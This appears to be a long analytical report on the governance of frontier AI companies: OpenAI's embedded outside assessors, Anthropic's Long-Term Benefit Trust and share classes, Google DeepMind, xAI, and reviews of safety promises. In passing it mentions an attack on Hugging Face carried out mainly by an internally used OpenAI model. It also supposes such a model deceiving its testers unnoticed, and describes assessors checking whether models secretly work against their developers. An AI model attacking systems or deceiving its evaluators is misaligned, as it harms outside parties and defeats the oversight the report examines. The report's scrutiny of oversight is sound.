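Six weeks after CBS News reported the dismissals, OpenAI announced that assessors from four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would work inside the company. Their access includes conversations with OpenAI's researchers and engineers, so staff have more official permission to talk than they would in a private chat.

The assessors are more limited in how they can use the answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo announced. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

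Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off monitoring during a test. If the logs confirm it, Apollo can publish the finding without relying on her account. If nobody kept logs, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm what she said. Managers may then work out who said it, particularly if only a few people ran the test. If the managers decline to attest to it, the public learns that OpenAI withheld confirmation of something, but perhaps not what.

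The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, as Sutskever did in his memo about Altman, and OpenAI should have a chance to correct errors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the pilot. That right discourages OpenAI from refusing, since an assessor can tell readers how often OpenAI refused.

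But a rule on what assessors may publish does not protect an employee who talked to them. SB 53 does not protect that employee either, because an assessor is not a government authority or a superior. Staff who have read Korbak's account may reasonably wonder whether an approved conversation could later count as a breach of trust. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

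### Protecting secrets without silencing staff

OpenAI has secrets that it should protect. The design of a frontier model could help a hostile government as well as a competitor, and Aschenbrenner complained that the company guarded its secrets too loosely. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. He has pleaded not guilty. A company facing threats like these cannot let every employee decide alone which outsiders to trust with its secrets.

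Secrecy rules also most restrict the people who know about dangers, because safety researchers have to discuss unreleased models, failed tests and weaknesses in monitoring, almost all of which are sensitive. If it is unclear what employees may share, a cautious employee will say less than the rules allow, and the company's evaluators will get less information than it promised them. Three dismissals at OpenAI could have that effect even if the company had good grounds for each one, because colleagues know only that people who talked to outsiders lost their jobs.

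The argument for secrecy is strongest for model designs, weights and details that would help an attacker, and much weaker for the fact that a test failed or that managers rejected a warning. OpenAI could give staff a written list of what they may tell assessors, and promise not to discipline anyone who keeps to the list when answering assessors' questions. Before dismissing a safety researcher over a suspected leak, the company could let someone outside management examine the evidence. The SSC's two nonprofit-only members could choose that person, who could publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets involved.

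California could help by adding approved outside evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports, provided they keep trade secrets confidential. Korbak might then have had a claim if he had told METR about a catastrophic danger, but an employee who sent a model's design to a competitor still would not.

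## Trusts and other structures at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

A warning from an employee helps only if someone above the managers can act on it, and at OpenAI a charity has that power. Anthropic has a trust that elects four of its seven directors, while the company's seven founders control most other votes. Google DeepMind asked Google for legal independence and did not get it, and xAI gave up its public-benefit status little more than a year after it was founded. Anthropic's trust has the most formal power, but directors it had chosen formed a majority of the board for only about a month between the trust's creation in 2023 and October 2026.

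### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 to help hold its directors to the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people who have no financial interest in the company and would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that relying on five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

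Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to hold its stock directly. Unlike the founders and the OpenAI Foundation, they therefore lose no money if their company delays a product. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, a trustee with an ordinary pension fund may own a little of the company indirectly, but too little to matter.

Only one of the first five trustees remains, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, the only technical AI safety researcher in the original group, left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, praised the leadership's commitment to safety when he left. His statement gives no hint of a dispute, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic published it on its own website.

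Three newer trustees served alongside Shah in October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, lists AI safety first among the expertise trustees are meant to have, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke's experience supervising banks may be useful, but the trustees would need technical advice to judge whether the directors they elect are asking the right questions about a model.

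### How long the trust took to elect a majority

Anthropic phased in the trust's power to elect directors as time passed and the company raised more money. The trust was due to elect a majority of the board within four years, and it elected its fourth director after about two years and seven months.

| Date | Event | Directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the trust | 0 |
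| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins the board | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joins | 3 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |
| 7 October 2026 | His seat is still empty | 3 of 6 |

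The empty seat is harder to excuse than the time the trust took to choose directors, since the trust met its own deadline and choosing carefully takes time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's charter then let the chief executive break tied board votes unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, while Anthropic prepared to list, the trust's three directors could not win a vote on their own. If the other three had opposed them, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would usually have decided.

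Nothing public suggests that the board ever split this way. But the trust had an easy remedy, which was to elect a fourth director.

### How the listing divided power

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explains most of them in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Share of profits |
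|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

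General votes include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, hold two of those seats. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people can decide any of these votes. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders.

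The founders' votes far exceed their ownership. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, and together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. They could give away nearly all of these shares and keep their 50.1% of the votes. The Class F share expires once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, adds that Anthropic's directors will then start serving staggered three-year terms. Replacing them would take years, both for a hostile buyer and for shareholders with a good reason to want change.

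The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its managers, on its nominating committee, where she helps run the board's search for candidates. The trust still elects its four directors.

Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus, including the difficulty shareholders may have in replacing directors and managers. According to the prospectus, Class A holders will also generally be unable to affect the outcome of a vote.

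### Who can replace the chief executive

If the trustees decide that Anthropic needs a new chief executive, they have to act through the board, which has the power to dismiss him. If the trustees' four board seats are all filled, those directors agree, and a simple majority is enough, the board can dismiss him over the objections of the other three. If one of the four refuses, the trustees can replace that director and the board can vote again.

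This is simpler than OpenAI's equivalent procedure, where dismissal needs two-thirds of the non-employee directors. Anthropic's trustees also do not sit on its board, so they would not be reversing their own decision. But with one of the four seats empty, a three-to-three vote would leave him in office.

The founders could make the dismissal hard to sustain by using their 50.1% to keep Amodei on the board as an ordinary director. He might also keep his say over the founders' share. Founders can lose their place in the company that holds that share if they quit, die, sell too many shares, or are removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which republished a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus. A chief executive dismissed over a disagreement about safety might not meet any of these conditions.

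The Class T share also gives the trust no way to keep staff from leaving. Several of the other founders run important parts of Anthropic, including its research and its supply of computing power. If they resigned in protest, the trustees would face much the same problem as OpenAI's directors did in November 2023.

### Who can block a release

Anthropic's trust has no direct power to stop a model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, says in its summary that the trust can halt company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true only if the trust halts decisions through the directors it elects.

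Before the listing, Anthropic's charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave the trustees a chance to speak to their directors or replace them. Replacing directors would probably have taken too long to affect an ordinary product launch a few days away.

A majority of the board could order managers to wait. It is less clear whether managers have to ask the board first. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board and the trust before going ahead. Both bodies would therefore learn of the decision in time to object, but they had no formal veto.

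Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but Anthropic has not announced that its committee has this power, so OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on this point.

Managers at Anthropic have voluntarily held models back. They limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the filing shows who can pause a release and that investors should test "whether that authority survives a missed revenue target".

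That test may be close to Anthropic's real situation. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's filings that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a three-month delay made Anthropic miss such a target, its directors would have to weigh the model's danger against the loss of some of that money. A director committed to the mission could sincerely worry about that loss, because the money also pays for safety research.

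### Who can abolish the trust

A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This power is meant as a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions, and the required supermajority rises over time.

Some protection of this kind is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue strange aims. But a critic from the website AI Lab Watch argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. As of early October 2026, Anthropic still had not published it, or a voting agreement that loops thinks might restrict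 which directors the trust can elect.

The charter protects the trust better. As of October, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Delaware law also requires a company's board to approve most charter amendments before shareholders vote on them, so the trust's four directors could block an attempt to take away its powers by amending the charter. An amendment to the trust agreement might bypass those directors.

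Since the listing, public shareholders have been unable to outvote the founders. Insiders are best placed to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to do so with the support of the employees, who have their own class of voting shares.

Requiring the employees' support is a check on founders whom the staff no longer trust, but it would be a weak one in a repeat of November 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in support of their ousted chief executive. Anthropic's employees could side with the founders by voting. They might support the trust instead, since many joined the company because of its attention to safety, but the trustees would have to persuade them during a crisis.

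The prospectus also states that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public purpose if the trust no longer held the Class T stock, KSL reports. But the trustees, who were supposed to choose directors likely to take that duty seriously, would lose their role in choosing them.

### The trust and the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's trust chooses only a majority of Anthropic's, but it is much more separate from the company than the foundation is from OpenAI.

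| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Trustees elect their successors each year | Directors choose their successors |
| People also on the company's board | None of the four trustees | Nine of eleven directors |
| Financial interest in the company | None | 26% of the equity at the restructuring |
| Information | Advance notice of some actions; its directors see board papers | The safety committee's chair attends company board meetings |
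| Outside supervision | No regulator with a specific role | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |

The trust is better placed than the Foundation to disagree with the company it oversees, because its members own no shares and don't also sit on the company's board. But they are less well placed to know what is happening inside the company. Anthropic could keep them better informed by letting a trustee observe board meetings.

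The trust's lack of money is also a disadvantage, because it has no wealth like the Foundation's to spend on experts or outside research. Anthropic keeps its philanthropic money inside the company. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, with another 2% at the board's discretion each time the company's value grows by half above a baseline. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected before the listing, 5% would be worth $75 billion.

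Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a wholly owned company, not a charity, so that it can choose between different forms of giving. This structure also means that Anthropic controls the fund and that the rules protecting a charity's assets do not automatically apply. The trustees can influence the fund only through the directors they elect. The founders' personal giving pledges are separate from the fund.

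The Foundation and Anthropic's trust differ most in who supervises them. If the Foundation's directors neglect its mission, an attorney general can take them to court. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a legal form that serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Under the design described on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The trustees are supposed to check the company and these stockholders, who are likely to sue if the trustees harm the business but not if they do nothing.

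An attorney general could argue that a trust for the benefit of humanity is charitable and falls under state supervision, but none appears to have done so. Public authorities and shareholders can take legal action against Anthropic or its directors, but not over whether the trustees are doing their job. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish misleading statements to investors, and California could use the consumer law it has used against OpenAI. Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue the directors for failing to balance profit and purpose.

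### Google DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind was an independent London laboratory until Google bought it in 2014. Its founders worried about one company controlling very powerful AI, and they made an ethics board a condition of the sale. They then spent years negotiating for further safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Google ended the talks that spring.

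DeepMind had little bargaining power by then because Google owned it outright and paid for its researchers and computers. The founders could have resigned, as OpenAI's staff later threatened to do, but they would have had to leave their research and equipment behind. Anthropic's founders set up their trust while they still controlled the company and could require new investors to accept it. This timing probably explains more of the difference between the two companies' governance than any disagreement about safety.

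In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, runs it and reports to Google's chief executive. Google DeepMind has two internal bodies for safety decisions:

- The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and products against Google's AI principles. Its chairs are senior managers.
- The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from future systems. Shane Legg, another of the founders, leads it.

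Both councils consist of employees, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, required an appropriate governance body to approve the safety case for a risky model before general release. The framework named these councils and a Google-wide one as examples but did not specify which would decide. A council that included Legg would probably know far more about the technology than Anthropic's trustees or most of OpenAI's directors, but it would have no means of resisting Google's management in a disagreement.

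Google's management answers to the board of its parent company, Alphabet, an ordinary corporation without a special public purpose. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each. Google and Anthropic both have founders who can outvote the public, but Anthropic also has a trust that fills seats on its board.

### xAI and the end of its public purpose

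Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's legal form for a company with a public purpose. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own public purpose. xAI had not announced the change.

xAI did not need a regulator's approval to drop its benefit status. Shareholders can vote to remove that status, and a dominant founder of a private company can easily win the vote. Outsiders did not notice xAI's change for more than a year. By contrast, the attorneys general spent a year examining OpenAI's restructuring, which kept a public purpose.

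Giving up the status probably had little legal effect, but it meant xAI no longer had to explain how it was serving its purpose. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, whose stock-market listing later that year concentrated power with him, according to the Reuters report on Anthropic's founders. If someone at xAI believes a model is too dangerous to release, no trust or charity has the power to overrule Musk.

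### Do all these structures follow the market?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published Lévesque's comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the day Anthropic listed. She observes that all three started from the idea that AI is too important to leave to corporate incentives, but end up moving "to the beat of the market".

She attributes this to the cost of the technology. Companies must keep raising money to train and run their models, and investors expect a return. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience.

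This is largely persuasive as a description of how the companies have behaved, but much weaker as evidence that structure makes no difference. All three hire from the same small group of researchers, compete for the same chips and sell to many of the same customers. These shared pressures could make them behave alike even if their structures would lead them to act differently under other conditions.

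Directors who cared only about the mission might also make choices that look commercial. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone. That position could reflect concern for the mission or a commercial motive presented as concern for the mission, and outsiders could not tell which from the decision itself.

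The need to raise money explains Google's behavior least well, because Google can pay for much of its AI research from advertising profits and so has less need to please new investors. If it behaves as the other companies do, the need to raise money cannot be the whole cause. Competition for customers may be enough to explain the behavior, or Google may follow the market because it is an ordinary company, which would suggest that corporate structure does matter.

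There is some evidence that the companies differ. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has chosen not to develop image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, to save computing power for research and safety. This is a sacrifice, though the same computing power could also serve its profitable business customers. Nothing suggests that the trust had a part in the decision, which may reflect the founders' preferences more than any requirement of the company's structure.

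The strongest support for Lévesque's argument is the history of these structures. Investors and staff reversed the OpenAI board's boldest decision within days. OpenAI later removed its profit caps, Google refused to give DeepMind independence, and xAI dropped its public purpose. In each case, people with money or control changed or prevented the arrangement before it could constrain them for long. Anthropic's trust is the main counterexample, because it kept its four seats through one of the largest listings in history. But investors had little reason to demand its removal, because it had never publicly opposed management. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance.

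A better test would look at decisions where the structures should have produced different results, such as a release that promised large profits but carried a serious risk, and on which the trust's directors and the founders' directors disagreed. Anthropic could publish how often its board has split this way and which side won. Three years of unanimous votes would give the trust's supporters little evidence that it has changed anything, though they would not prove that it is useless.

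## What outside reviewers found when they checked the promises

Outsiders struggle to tell whether a trust or a charity changes a company's decisions, and simpler promises are nearly as hard to check. In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain campaign reviewed the 20 commitments in OpenAI's restructuring agreements and could confirm only five. OpenAI has since let four outside organisations begin work inside the company, but it controls much of what they can see and publish. Six AI companies have also agreed to hire safety auditors by the end of the year, though the terms for the auditors are still unclear.

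### The review of OpenAI's 20 commitments

Five people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed Not For Private Gain's review. The campaign had opposed the restructuring, but it regards the attorneys general's concessions as worth defending. The reviewers compared each of OpenAI's commitments with the public record, mainly company announcements, trial testimony, lawsuits and press reports. In November 2025, they had also published five indicators to watch over the following year. One was whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) got its own staff, so that test predates the Hugging Face attack.

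| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's Class N stock; identical missions; publication of the OpenAI Charter; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets; the Foundation's approval of six kinds of action; the SSC's status and approval right; its chair's separate role; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; annual training |
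| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule on safety; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the first annual report |

Four of the five confirmed commitments required OpenAI only to leave something in place: its headquarters, a class of shares, a mission and a page on its website. The evidence for the fifth is Zico Kolter's testimony that the SSC had twice formally asked for a delay, requests the public knows about only because Elon Musk sued.

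"Presumed compliant" means little more than that the reviewers saw no sign of a breach. For example, they found nothing public about how often OpenAI meets the attorneys general or what they discuss. Both attorneys general know whether the meetings took place and could confirm it without revealing what anyone said.

The reviewers did not apply the same standard throughout. The agreements require OpenAI Group's charter to contain the mission-only rule, and it does. They still rated this commitment "potentially noncompliant", because the Hugging Face attack and other incidents made them doubt that the company was following the rule. Someone who graded only the wording would probably rate OpenAI higher on it. The reviewers also acknowledged that the board has enough independent directors if independence only means not working for OpenAI. They presumed that OpenAI was complying with eight other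 commitments despite almost no evidence either way, and someone who wanted proof of performance would accept few of those presumptions.

The rating on resources has firmer support, because the Foundation had announced no staff to help oversee the company.

One of the two open items may now be met. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October, counts him as the required second nonprofit-only director. On that reading, outsiders can now confirm six of the 20 commitments. The number would stay at five under the stricter reading of the memorandum, which required a director from 2025 to give up a company seat.

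### The missing annual report

The other open item is a public report on OpenAI Group's progress towards its mission, promised at least once a year. Delaware law requires less, since a PBC there only has to report to its shareholders every two years. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around the same date in 2026.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. It may argue that it could not describe a full year until the year had ended, and a delay of a few weeks would do little harm in itself. But a court could see at once whether a report exists, while most of the other commitments are harder to check. If OpenAI has missed the deadline, the attorneys general have an easy case for demanding the report.

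The report is also the best opportunity to replace some of the reviewers' presumptions with evidence. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, several of which would fill gaps that no outsider can fill:

- what OpenAI told the SSC about earlier incidents, when it did so, and what the committee did in response
- figures for the SSC's resources that readers can compare from year to year
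- occasions when directors' duties to the company and the nonprofit conflicted, and what they decided
- whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers

The agreements require a report on progress towards the mission, and a company could write one mostly about scientific discoveries and charitable grants. The campaign expects a lot about grants, because OpenAI has been more willing to discuss them than to discuss its oversight. Such a report might satisfy the memorandum's wording and still leave out everything on the list.

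### Where the critics disagree

*OpenAI Report Card* is more critical of OpenAI than Not For Private Gain is. In May 2026 its publishers told California's attorney general that the board structure lacked adequate safeguards for independent oversight. In October they concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". They think it was "never realistic" to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profit. Not For Private Gain considers the agreements an important protection that the attorneys general should enforce.

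The two groups also disagree about facts. The report card accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but Not For Private Gain rates the commitment to keep the mission unchanged as "compliant". Not For Private Gain is right about the legal mission, since only a tax form changed. The report card is stronger on business ties because it covers them in more detail.

Neither group has access to OpenAI's internal records, but some government agencies can demand them. According to the report card, the Federal Trade Commission served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, seeking documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. A company that refuses such a demand can end up in court. If the commission publishes what it learns, it could settle questions the campaigners have raised.

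In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an expert panel grades several companies on governance and other subjects, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Readers can use the grades to compare companies, but a company could earn a better grade than its rivals and still break its own promises.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It made an unusually precise promise to give the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

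OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to getting its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI said it closed the team to integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research.

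The promise was precise, but that did little to help outsiders check it because they could not see how much computing power the team used. OpenAI could in principle still keep the promise by giving the promised amount to other safety research by mid-2027, but it would need to publish a running total for outsiders to confirm this.

### Four safety teams closed

*OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years: Superalignment; AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for advanced AI; Mission Alignment; and Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models.

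OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, says OpenAI reassigned Preparedness's duties to other groups after the attack on Hugging Face. The report card places the change just before the attack. A reorganisation in early July could help explain why staff failed to connect the warning signs, but one in August or later could have been part of the response. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack.

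Closing a team does not necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. Specialists who sit with the engineers building a model may hear about problems sooner than a separate department would. This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's approach, and the company's 2024 explanation relied on the same reasoning.

Placing safety specialists on product teams does not answer the worry about independence, because a specialist there may report to someone with a launch date to meet. The SSC also loses a senior person its members could question, whose whole job is to know about catastrophic risks. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many people and how much computing power it devoted to safety before and after each closure.

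### Two safety frameworks

OpenAI published a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect. But OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates the new framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the old one.

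| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches Critical capability | OpenAI stops further development until it has specified suitable safeguards | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent role |
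| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered in some cases | Largely not covered |

The last difference matters most after the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI used only internally. An employee who saw the company break the Preparedness Framework's rules on such a model might have no violation of SB 53 to report.

OpenAI wrote the new document for legal compliance, and most lawyers would advise a company to promise no more than the law requires if it can be fined for falling short. OpenAI could also say that it has kept its broader policy and added a second one. Not For Private Gain replies that a company fully committed to the broader policy would have little reason to leave so much of it out of the enforceable version. The argument is persuasive about the pause at Critical capability, one of OpenAI's most important promises. It is less persuasive about the Safety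 Advisory Group, since a company may reasonably want to reorganise an internal committee without risking a fine.

The older framework still has some legal weight, since California's consumer-law suit also accuses OpenAI of not following it.

OpenAI had also promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old. The company may have reviewed it and changed nothing, which the wording allows. But the framework also said OpenAI would update it before any model reached Critical capability, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical before doing so.

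### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The company announced its first four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
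| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |

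Their access goes well beyond what outside testers usually get. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, it includes unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will be able to examine records of how OpenAI corrected problems during training, which would be very hard to reconstruct from a finished model.

The assessors' access still falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts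 Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Starting gradually is sensible when outsiders are handling secret model designs. But the restriction on conversations does more harm than most of the other restrictions, because staff had noticed odd behaviour weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and an assessor who saw only the records OpenAI selected might have missed it. Internal messages would probably have been among the best places to look for signs of it.

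Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides equipment and desks. Not being paid removes an obvious reason to please the company, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger assessment planned for 2027. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, but he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

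Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so refusing has some downside for the company.

Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the text first and can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it discovered that such a model was deceiving its testers and that OpenAI's evaluations had missed this, the public might learn only that OpenAI's restrictions had affected the report. The ban would also have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

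The SSC, however, will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take a dispute to the committee, directly if necessary. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because it gives the SSC's part-time members expert information that has not passed through OpenAI's managers. The members would need to read it closely and act on it, and the public would need a way to know whether they had.

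OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers routinely allow such a delay so that attackers cannot exploit an unfixed flaw. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that managers ignored a warning, since no attacker could use that finding and customers might want to know about it before the next release.

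### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the accord is voluntary but "morally binding", so a company cannot be taken to court simply for ignoring it.

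The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same day the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

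The accord's dates make it easier to check, because by New Year anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish.

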